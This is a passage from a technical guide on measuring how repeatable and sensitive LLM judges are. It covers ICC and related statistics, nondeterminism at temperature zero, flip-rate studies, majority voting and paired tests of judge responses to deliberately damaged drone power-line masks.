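The run-to-run standard deviation is in score points and does not depend directly on how varied the items are. It is 0.6 for both test sets in the example above, and √0.05, or about 0.22, for the four images in the worked table. If a study gives only the ICC and the overall standard deviation of the scores, a reader can calculate the run-to-run standard deviation by multiplying the overall one by √(1 − ICC). Stanford AIMS Lab gives this formula for the standard error of measurement. Hossain and colleagues report the run-to-run standard deviation of the judge's confidence, but not of its score.

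With this number, a team can predict the ICC for a new set of items from an estimate of their variance. The team can also calculate the smallest drop in score that a monitor could distinguish from noise.

A single within-item standard deviation is an average over items. In the worked table, all the noise comes from image 3, which has a standard deviation of about 0.45, while the other three images have no spread. It helps to report the figure separately for low, middle and high scores, or to add a high percentile. To calculate the single figure, the tester should average the variances and then take the square root. Averaging the four standard deviations instead would give 0.11, half the correct value.

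### Constant judges, coarse scales and ceilings

The ICC, like kappa, is undefined for a judge that answers "4" to everything. Its scores don't vary between items or between runs on the same item, so the formula divides zero by zero.

A nearly constant judge is more likely to mislead. Suppose a judge scores 100 images five times each and returns 499 fours and a single five. All five scores match on 99% of the images, but MSB and MSW are both exactly 0.002, so the ICC is 0. Both figures are correct because the judge almost never changes its score, and the only variation in its scores is noise. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating journal policies, describes high agreement with low reliability as rare. This combination may be more common in monitoring, where most outputs are good.

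Whole-number scales distort measurements of run-to-run noise. Suppose a judge forms an impression on a continuous scale, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, and rounds it to the nearest whole number. An item with an average impression of 4.0 gets a 4 about 99% of the time. An item at 3.5 is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4, so its recorded standard deviation is 0.5. The impression is equally stable in both cases, but the recorded within-item standard deviation depends on how close the item is to a rounding boundary.

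A ceiling on the scale raises agreement and pushes the within-item standard deviation toward zero, but only because the judge can't give a higher score. If the scale stops at 5, two good masks that would get a 5.2 and a 5.8 on a longer scale both get a 5 on nearly every repeat. The ICC can move either way, since the ceiling removes differences between items as well as noise. The same happens at the bottom of the scale, where a bad mask and a worse one both get a 1.

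Adding points to the rating scale can make a judge more reliable, up to a limit. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured the marginal reliability of seven LLM judges on dialogue. Like the ICC, marginal reliability is a share of variance. It is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty about the estimates. For judgments of how natural a reply sounded, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

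A scale's range matters even when the judge may use fractions. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on all three of their scales, and the ICC between human and LLM averages was 0.853 on 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10, and 0.840 on 0 to 100. When they converted each judge's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales, the judges' average ICC was 0.949 for toxicity but 0.740 for open-ended answers on MT-Bench. A team that changes its judge's scale should therefore repeat the repeatability test.

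The ICC also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The Stanford AIMS Lab says this assumption is usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly even steps.

### Where "good" and "excellent" come from

Shrout and Fleiss supplied the ICC formulas and their labels, and many studies now quote the bands in Koo and Li's guide for clinical researchers. Koo and Li suggest calling an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent, and they credit these bands to a textbook by Portney and Watkins. They also say that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, and they recommend using at least 30 varied items and three raters.

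*Reliability of Diagnosis and Clinical Efficacy of Cranial Osteopathy*, a systematic review, uses different bands, from Fleiss, in which anything above 0.75 is "excellent", so an ICC of 0.80 can be "good" or "excellent" depending on the source. The Bangla speech study even credits Koo and Li with a third set, in which "good" starts at 0.60.

Koo and Li apply their bands to the 95% confidence interval, and not to the estimate alone. For ICC(1,1), Shrout and Fleiss give the lower limit as:

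$$\frac{F_0/F^* - 1}{F_0/F^* + R - 1} \qquad \text{with } F_0 = \frac{\text{MSB}}{\text{MSW}}$$

F* is the 97.5th percentile of the F distribution with N − 1 and N(R − 1) degrees of freedom, which statistical software can supply. When image 3 has a stray 1, the ICC of the four images is 0.909, which looks excellent. But MSB/MSW is 51 and F* is about 4.08, so the lower limit is 0.70. The upper limit is 0.99, and the right description is "moderate to excellent". (The formula assumes normally distributed scores, so for four images on a five-point scale it is only a rough guide.)

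These bands are probably not much use for monitoring. They were written for clinical measurements, and an ICC can cross two of them when only the mix of items changes. A team would do better to check whether a within-item standard deviation of, say, 0.6 points is small compared with the drop it needs to detect.

### Omega, generalizability theory and item response models

Three other methods from psychological testing also appear in work on LLM judges. The first is McDonald's omega. According to Choi and colleagues, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used it to summarise how stable a judge's verdicts were under different random seeds. Omega allows some runs to follow the item's underlying quality more closely than others:

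$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2 + \sum_r \psi_r}$$

Each λ, called a loading, is how strongly one run's scores rise with the underlying quality, and each ψ is that run's noise variance. Identical runs of one judge should have equal loadings and equal noise variances, in which case omega equals the ICC of the average. With an item variance of 1.44, a noise variance of 0.36 and five runs, omega is 0.95, while the ICC of a single run is 0.80. Because these two values describe the same judge, an omega from one study isn't comparable with a single-run ICC from another. Omega is more useful when the columns of scores come from different models or different rubric questions, which may well have unequal loadings.

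Generalizability theory splits the error into sources, such as prompt wording and run-to-run noise, and then predicts how reliable a planned design would be. For a judge with several wordings of its prompt, the formula that Stanford AIMS Lab gives becomes:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{prompt}}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_p\, n_r}}$$

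Here n_p is the number of wordings and n_r is the number of runs of each. The middle term accounts for wordings that raise the scores of some items and lower those of others. Suppose the variance of this effect is 0.18, with the item and noise variances as before. Five runs of one prompt then give a G of 0.85, and one run of each of five prompts gives 0.93 with the same number of calls. The ICC from repeated runs would not measure this effect, because the prompt stays the same. To estimate the two error terms separately, the tester needs at least two runs of each item with each wording.

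Item response models drop the assumption of equal steps. Choi and colleagues used the graded response model, in which the chance of a score of k or higher depends on the item's underlying quality, θ:

$$\Pr(s \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to give a score below k as a score of at least k, and α is how sharply the judge separates items below the threshold from items above it. A judge that gives 5s only to very good items has a high threshold for 5, which the model keeps separate from the quality of the items. If α is 2, an item exactly at the threshold for a 4 has a 50% chance of getting at least a 4, and an item one unit above it has an 88% chance. The model can therefore describe how scores near a threshold split almost evenly between runs, a pattern that the within-item standard deviation hides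 by averaging.

Choi and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero and fitted the model to four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. On image-quality tasks, marginal reliability was high, between 0.80 and 0.96, but these small edits considerably changed how the judges used the scale. They conclude that such judges can rank images reliably as long as the prompt stays the same.

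The model needs enough scores in every category. If a judge only returns 3, 4 or 5, the data contain no information about its thresholds for the lower scores, and its fitted α and thresholds are not comparable with those of a judge that uses the whole scale. A drone judge tested mainly on good masks would have this problem, so the tester would need to add some bad masks before fitting the model.

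## How repeatable judges are, and why identical inputs get different verdicts

A judge's verdicts on the same input vary between runs mainly because the model picks its words partly at random and the server's arithmetic differs slightly from one call to the next. A customer can usually turn off the random word choice but usually can't control the arithmetic. Clear cases still get the same verdict nearly every time, but verdicts on close cases can split about evenly across runs.

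### Random word choice

A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a judge is choosing between the verdicts "3" and "4", and "4" has a raw score one point higher. At a temperature (T) of 1, the judge writes "4" about 73% of the time. This rises to about 88% at 0.5 and more than 99% at 0.2.

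Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, and chance affects every word of that explanation. If a judge happens to write "there is a small gap" early on, a low score becomes more likely than if it had written "the line is faint but complete".

In June 2026, Yagubyan measured the effect at temperature 1 with two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared two good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict. The paper's per-question figures imply that, for both judges, at least 18% of pairs of runs disagreed with each other.

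Flip rates on individual questions vary widely around the average. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight questions, but had a flip rate above 20% on another eight. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, which it gave in only 44% of runs.

These flip rates mix noise with order effects, because Yagubyan shuffled the answers between runs. A judge that always chose the first answer shown would pick each one about half the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured "A" on 21 of the 29 questions. The paper describes A both as the answer shown first and as the one GPT-4o-mini had written, so the judge may have preferred the first position, its own writing, or both.

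In the same study, each judge also scored every answer individually, 50 times, on a scale of 1 to 10, which avoids the problem of order. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are low partly because nearly all the answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so scores varied little between answers. Repeated scores of the same answer typically had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, which gives a single score a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points.

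Setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan used only ten runs here, which lowers the measured rate but explains little of the drop. Even an item judged by coin toss would have an average flip rate of 38% over ten runs, compared with 44% over fifty. The paper describes these runs as a repeat of the same comparison, so Yagubyan probably shuffled the answers here too, and order effects may explain some of the remaining flips.

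### What still varies at temperature zero

At temperature zero the model always takes the word with the highest raw score, but the raw scores can change slightly. They come from long sums, and computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds two 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

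Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time, and a language model producing text normally uses no operations whose result depends on which calculation finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) therefore rejects the common explanation that the order of addition changes because the chip runs many calculations in parallel and adds the results in the order they finish.

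The lab attributes the differences to batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. With a large batch, each processing unit on the chip can compute a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some units idle, so the software may split a sum into parts, add them up separately and then combine them, which changes the order of addition. The lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for the same row.

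Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server would return identical results if it received the same set of requests again, but a user controls only their own requests.

If batching is the cause, forcing the software to add in the same order for every batch size should remove the variation. In a test reported in UNC Charlotte slides on the lab's work, 1,000 runs of one prompt on Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, but with the fixed order all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of variation in SGLang, a program for running language models, and mentions a second source, a cache that reuses earlier calculations when prompts begin the same way.

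A tiny numerical difference can change the model's next word only when the two most likely words are almost tied. But once one word differs, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the explanation and the verdict may differ too.

Two other causes are plausible but have less evidence. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which a routing step sends each word to only a few of many sub-networks. If a sub-network can accept only a limited number of words from each batch, other users' requests could affect which sub-networks process the judge's words. Providers may also spread identical requests over different generations of hardware. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation may give different results on another chip or software version, but we can't infer from this how often a judge's verdict would change.

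Ayyagari lists all three causes as hypotheses, because a customer of a commercial service can measure only the verdicts, not what happens on the server. Yorke (2026) reports in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty tested judges run on researchers' own machines and found no variation at temperature zero, but substantial variation above it. This indirectly supports the hypothesis that the remaining differences come from sharing a server with other users.

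### Flip rates at temperature zero

Ayyagari published the largest of these tests in September 2026. Ten models had answered the prompts in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). Four judges compared each answer with a fixed reference answer, ten times each, at temperature zero. The reference answer always came first, so order effects can't have caused the flips. The table gives the share of pairs of runs that disagreed:

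| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Haiku looks about 40 times as stable as Sonnet 4.5, but some of that gap may come from the test itself. The provider's caching was left on, so stored replies may have been reused more often for one judge than for another. Haiku's stability also depends on which answers it compares. In a pilot with 80 Arena-Hard prompts, it compared answers from two Gemini models and flipped on 2.9% of run pairs, more than 20 times its rate in the main test. The closeness of those answers may not be the only reason for the higher rate, because the pilot also let judges give their verdicts in free text.

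Yorke's study, from October 2026, found a much higher rate. It used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero to compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. Yorke ran the default setup three times on one day. On average, the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) differed between two runs on 21.2% of prompts.

Several features of the design raise this rate. Yorke chose two models that score almost equally on the benchmark, so many comparisons were close. Each outcome also combines two judge calls, one for each order of the answers, and a change in either call can change the outcome. If the judge declares a tie in one order and slightly prefers an answer in the other order, the scoring rule counts a win for that answer. Treating those cases as ties lowers the rate to 19.3%, so the scoring rule explains only a small part of the rate.

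The reply format seems to matter more. GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning in the default setup. In four other setups it returned only a verdict label, and reruns changed 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes. A long explanation gives small numerical differences more chances to change a word, which may be why the verdicts were less stable with reasoning. But the label-only prompts based on the default criteria also left out other instructions, such as the one to look for errors.

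Repeatability alone is a poor reason to choose the label-only format. With the default criteria, dropping the reasoning raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, so some of the extra stability may come from the judge picking a winner less often.

### Which items change

The flips in Ayyagari's study were concentrated on a minority of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Ayyagari considers these items close calls, but identifies them by their flips, so the result can't show that closeness causes the flips.

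Yorke's test is more convincing because it measured closeness in a separate run. The margin is the strength of the judge's preference, averaged over both orders, from 0 for a tie to 2 for a strong preference both times. When GPT-4.1 judged the same prompts twice more, the outcome changed on:

| Margin in the separate run | Prompts whose outcome changed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
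| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a prompt near the boundary needs a smaller shift to cross it. For the same reason, items that score close to a monitor's fixed threshold will cause most of its inconsistent alarms.

The type of task matters as well. In October 2025, Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each at a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, and on MT-Bench, where it compares two conversations, Krippendorff's alpha was:

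| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Repeatability also varies by criterion within a task. When DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B rated summaries from 1 to 5, each model's ratings agreed well across runs on coherence and factual consistency, but very poorly on fluency. Alpha depends on the mix of items, so the low value for fluency may be partly because most of the summaries were about equally fluent.

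Missing context makes verdicts less stable. Ayyagari's judges also scored MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10, without seeing the first part of the conversation when they scored the second. Some of the second questions made little sense alone, such as those asking the model to revise its previous answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the spread of scores across runs was 0.11 points on first answers and 0.21 on second answers. A monitoring team that finds a noisy group of items should check whether the judge has the information it needs to score them.

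Judges can be close to 100% repeatable on questions with a clear yes or no answer. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, asked four judges whether computer-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, all at temperature zero. Across 90 runs, verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average, although agreement for the DeepSeek model fell to 88.6% on one question that combined several conditions.

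The reasons were far less stable. When the question was whether a review stayed within 200 words, only about 19% of runs gave the most common word count. A judge might report 185 words on one run and 192 on another, and answer "yes" both times. With a limit of 190 words, the same miscounting would have changed the verdict. The apparent stability of the verdicts therefore depends on few texts being near the limit.

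For questions of tone and style, 35% to 83% of runs gave the most common reason. These figures are harder to interpret because Shergadwala grouped the reasons with software whose strict similarity test may have counted some rewordings as different reasons. Shergadwala recommends leaving anything countable to ordinary code. In the drone example, a short program could count the separate pieces of a broken mask, and the judge would only have to decide whether the breaks are real.

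### Stable averages from unstable verdicts

Although a fifth of Yorke's outcomes changed between runs, the overall score hardly moved. The three runs scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, about as even a split as coin tosses would give.

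Ayyagari found the same with whole rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in its top one, top three and top five on all ten runs, and each of the four judges ranked the same model first every time. Near-ties lower down were less stable. Gemini reversed the order of two Llama models on four of the ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs on Arena-Hard.

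Rerunning a judge doesn't reveal all the uncertainty in an average, because the choice of items also adds uncertainty. On Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's ranking were too close to separate statistically. Ayyagari calculated that even a perfectly repeatable judge would have left six pairs unresolved, because 500 prompts were too few.

A judge may therefore be good enough to follow a daily average but too noisy to justify an alarm about one output. Suppose its scores have a within-item standard deviation of 0.6 points. When the scores for 500 images are averaged, random noise moves the result by only about 0.6/√500, or 0.03 points. But an operator deciding whether to send a drone back for another look at one power line has a single score, which typically varies by about 0.6 points.

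This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If the provider changes the model and every score falls by half a point, the average also falls by half a point, however many images it covers.

### What majority voting repairs

One way to make a single verdict more dependable is to run the judge several times and take the most common answer. If there are two possible verdicts and the judge gives its usual one with probability p on each run, the chance that a majority of K runs (an odd number) gives the usual verdict is:

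$$P_K = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{K-j}$$

| Usual verdict on one run | 3 runs | 11 runs | 51 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The closer the split, the more runs it takes. For 95% confidence, the number needed is roughly:

$$K \approx \frac{2.7\,p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

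The denominator is the square of the usual verdict's lead over 50%, so halving a small lead roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. An item that gets its usual verdict 60% of the time needs about 65 runs, and one at 55% needs about 270.

Yagubyan's results follow this pattern. The study drew smaller sets of runs at random from the 50 comparisons at temperature 1 and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. Averaged over GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, a single run matched 86.6% of the time. Three runs were enough to reach 90%, and 11 were enough to reach 95%. On the 14 questions with average flip rates below 10%, three runs reached 95%. The other 15 questions needed 15 runs to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

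The 95% is agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge gets an item wrong on 70% of runs, a single run has a 30% chance of being right, but a majority vote over 11 runs has only an 8% chance. Voting also can't remove a preference for the first answer if the answers stay in the same order, although shuffling them between votes can help balance it out.

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether voting brings verdicts closer to human labels. They used balanced accuracy on SummaC, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones:

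| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude, on weak evidence, that turning off sampling hurts performance. The losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation of the differences between ordinary runs. Losses that small may be acceptable in a monitor if temperature zero removes most of the flips.

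Most items need few votes and a few need very many, so using the same number for all of them makes little sense. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 runs to find the borderline comparisons, then 20 to 50 runs on those. A monitoring team could stop after the first step and send the items with split votes to a person, who can check in the image whether the mask follows the line.

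## Measuring a judge's response to controlled degradation

To test a judge's sensitivity, the tester chooses a fault, introduces it at several levels of severity, confirms that quality fell, has the judge score every copy, and compares the scores item by item. A mistake at any of these steps can make a poor judge look sensitive.

### Choosing a fault and confirming that quality fell

The fault should be one that the deployed system makes and that its users care about, such as a break in a power-line mask. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) show why in *GAUGE*. They tested a judge that scores AI customer-service agents, and damaged one agent by limiting its output length, the number of steps it could take and the errors it could make before stopping. The damage mostly cut conversations short. A simple check of whether each conversation had finished tracked the agents' real success slightly better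 than the judge did, with a rank correlation of 0.87 against 0.80. But only 3.5% of 1,485 failures by ordinary agents were conversations that had been cut short, so the check would have missed nearly all of them.

The tester can damage the output directly, for example by erasing part of a mask, or degrade the input so that the system produces a faulty one. Hossain and colleagues degraded the input, adding fog and other effects to each image before the network drew the mask. This produces more realistic faults, but it changes the picture as well as the mask, and the tester can't be sure how bad the new mask will be.

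For direct damage, the severity levels could erase 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the detected line. Each level should keep the damage from the level below and add to it, so that every copy is worse than the one before. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) set severity in text by the probability that each word is dropped or given typing errors.

A severity label only describes what the tester did, so the tester also needs to measure how far quality fell. If people have already traced the lines in some archived images, the tester can calculate the intersection over union between each damaged mask and its tracing. Bodhwani and colleagues used a similar measure, a mostly automatic check of whether the agent had completed the customer's task. The success rate fell from 0.66 for the best version of the agent to 0.05 for the worst. The judge's score fell only from 0.54 to 0.21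 on the same scale, and ratings of how satisfying the conversation felt barely changed. Without the success rate, a tester might have concluded that the damage was mild.

Where no such measure exists, people can compare the copies without knowing which is which. Chen and colleagues excluded any type of edit for which agreement between annotators fell below 0.75, a threshold they set in advance. High agreement alone did not show that an edit had its intended effect. The annotators agreed well about edits that restated a single observation as a general fact, but judged that only 26 of the 45 had made the claim stronger.

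If a language model creates the damage, a different model should check it, and neither should be the judge. The choice of model to create the damage also affects the result. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing judges, used two models to create the same types of edit. Switching models changed the judges' detection rate, the share of damaged answers they marked down, by an average of 7.5 percentage points, but changed their response to harmless edits by only 0.5 points. Detection rates are therefore comparable only between judges that scored the same damaged items.

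The judge then scores all the copies with the same prompt and settings, each in a new context. The tester should mix clean and damaged copies in random order. If the clean copies all went first and the provider changed the model halfway through, any resulting shift in scores would look like an effect of the damage.

### Analysing the paired differences

For each item i, the tester averages the scores over runs and subtracts the damaged copy's average from the clean copy's:

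$$\Delta_i = \bar{s}_{i,\text{clean}} - \bar{s}_{i,\text{damaged}}$$

A positive Δ is a drop in score. With N items, the mean drop and the standard deviation of the drops are:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i \qquad\qquad s_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta})^2}$$

Four other results follow from these:

$$\text{95\% interval} = \bar{\Delta} \pm t^* \frac{s_\Delta}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}}$$

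$$d_z = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{share scored lower} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0]$$

Here t* is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, and t is the statistic for a paired test of whether the true mean drop is zero. The paired effect size, d_z, is the mean drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops across items.

Suppose two judges score the same six damaged masks:

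| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Drops | 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| Mean drop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation of drops | 0.63 | 1.55 |
| 95% interval for the mean drop | 0.34 to 1.66 | −0.63 to 2.63 |
| t | 3.87 | 1.58 |
| p-value (two-sided) | 0.012 | 0.17 |
| d_z | 1.58 | 0.65 |
| Share scored lower | 83% | 33% |

The mean drops are identical, but judge B missed the damage on four of the six masks. A monitor that has to catch individual bad masks would do better with judge A.

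The t-test assumes the drops follow a roughly normal distribution, which is doubtful for six whole numbers. A permutation test avoids this assumption. If the damage had no effect, each drop would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the tester tries every combination of signs and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one. Judge A has five nonzero drops, which give 32 combinations, and only one reaches the real total. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/32, or about 0.03. Judge B has only two nonzero drops, so its p-value is 1/4.

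A simpler test counts how many items scored lower and how many scored higher, but it ignores the size of the changes. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a modified model has lost quality, argues for a permutation test because a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 is stronger evidence than a fall from 0.60 to 0.59. If three items drop by 3 points each and two rise by 1 point each, the counting test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.50 and the permutation test gives 0.125.

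Both tests treat the items as independent. Runs on the same image are not independent, so the tester averages over them first, and five runs on each of 200 images give 200 drops rather than 1,000. Neighbouring frames from one flight show nearly the same scene, so it is safer to average the drops within each flight and treat each flight as one item.

### Interpreting d_z

*A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes d_z as a signal-to-noise measure. It equals t divided by √N, so unlike t, it doesn't grow just because the tester adds more items.

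d_z also doesn't measure how many points the score drops. A judge that lowers its score by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, has a d_z of 2. A judge that lowers its score by 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, has a d_z of only 1. The first judge's response is more consistent, but a drop of 0.1 would rarely take a mask's score below an alarm threshold. If a judge lowered every score by exactly one point, d_z would be undefined because the standard deviation would be zero. The tester should always report the mean drop alongside d_z.

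Cohen's d for two separate groups has a different denominator. It divides the difference between the group means by the standard deviation of the scores, while d_z divides by the standard deviation of the drops. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the relation between the two standard deviations. If clean and damaged scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of r, it leads to:

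$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the damage lowers them by half a point on average, so that d is 0.5. If r is 0.5, d_z is also 0.5. If r is 0.9, because good images mostly still score higher than bad ones after the damage, d_z is 1.12. By Cohen's benchmarks, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the same half-point drop could be "medium" or "large" depending on the formula. Lakens considers these benchmarks arbitrary.

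The number of runs affects d_z too. Averaging R runs reduces the noise in each drop:

$$s_\Delta^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{response}} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{R}$$

The first term is how much the judge's true response varies between items, and the second is multiplied by 2 because both the clean and the damaged scores contain noise. If the mean drop is 1 point, the true response varies by 0.5 points and run-to-run noise is 0.6 points, d_z is 1.02 with one run per copy and 1.59 with five. A monitor that scores each frame once is in the one-run case.

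If the drops are normally distributed, the tester can convert d_z into the share of items whose score fell, which Lakens calls the common language effect size. A d_z of 0.5 corresponds to 69% and a d_z of 1 to 84%. The conversion works badly on coarse scales because many scores stay the same. For judge B it gives 74%, but the real share was 33%, so the tester should count the items directly.

### The same ratio in clinical measurement

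Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use questionnaires to track whether patients improve. *Measuring change over time* (Guyatt, Walter and Norman, 1987) pointed out that a questionnaire can be reliable but unresponsive to change, or the reverse. It proposed an index that divides the smallest change that matters to patients by the variability among patients whose condition is stable.

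When the index is applied to a judge, undamaged items scored twice take the place of stable patients. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or 0.85. If the smallest drop worth an alarm is one point, the index is 1/0.85, or about 1.2. Because this calculation uses no damaged items, a team can use it to check whether the judge's noise is low enough, but not whether the judge will respond to a fault.

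A different clinical ratio, the standardised response mean, is the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which is the same as d_z. It is still used, for instance in *Psychometric Evaluation of the PRO-CTCAE Average Composite Score*, which calculates it separately for patients who said they had got worse, stayed the same or improved.

*The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) reports that a panel of 43 experts rejected the standardised response mean, the paired t-test and Guyatt's index as measures of responsiveness. The panel objected that the first two measure the size of a change, not the quality of the instrument. The same objection applies to judges, since a tester can raise d_z just by damaging the items more.

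*The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness* replies that researchers usually give two questionnaires to the same patients at the same times. The patients' real change is then identical, so any difference between the two ratios must come from the questionnaires. This argument seems right for comparing judges on the same damaged items, but it doesn't apply when only one judge is tested. A higher d_z could also come from a judge that reacts strongly to the wrong thing.

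The panel preferred to predict in advance how changes in a questionnaire's scores should relate to changes in other measures. A tester with some labelled images can similarly check whether the masks that lost the most intersection over union also had the largest drops in the judge's scores.

### Testing whether scores keep falling

A useful judge should give lower scores as the damage gets worse. Hossain and colleagues test this with Spearman's rank correlation between the severity levels and the mean drops. With K levels and no ties, the formula is:

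$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k g_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Here g with subscript k is the gap between a level's rank in severity and its rank in mean drop. Three levels allow only six orders and four values of ρ:

| Mean drops, from the mildest damage to the most severe | ρ |
|---|---|
| smallest, middle, largest | 1 |
| smallest, largest, middle | 0.5 |
| middle, smallest, largest | 0.5 |
| middle, largest, smallest | −0.5 |
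| largest, smallest, middle | −0.5 |
| largest, middle, smallest | −1 |

If severity had no effect and the order were random, there would still be a one-in-six chance of a correlation (ρ) of 1. With five independent kinds of damage, the chance of at least one such result would be about 60%. The correlation also ignores the size of the drops, so mean drops of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give a ρ of 1.

More levels help. The chance of a perfect order is one in 24 with four levels and one in 120 with five. But the calculation still reduces hundreds of images to a handful of averages, and it is better to use the trend within each item. One way is to fit a straight line to each item's scores and take its slope:

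$$b_i = \frac{\sum_k (k - \bar{k})\, s_{i,k}}{\sum_k (k - \bar{k})^2}$$

If a mask scores 5 when clean and 4, 4 and 2 at levels 1 to 3, its slope is −0.9 points per level. As with the drops, the tester can then report the slopes' mean, an interval and the share that are negative.

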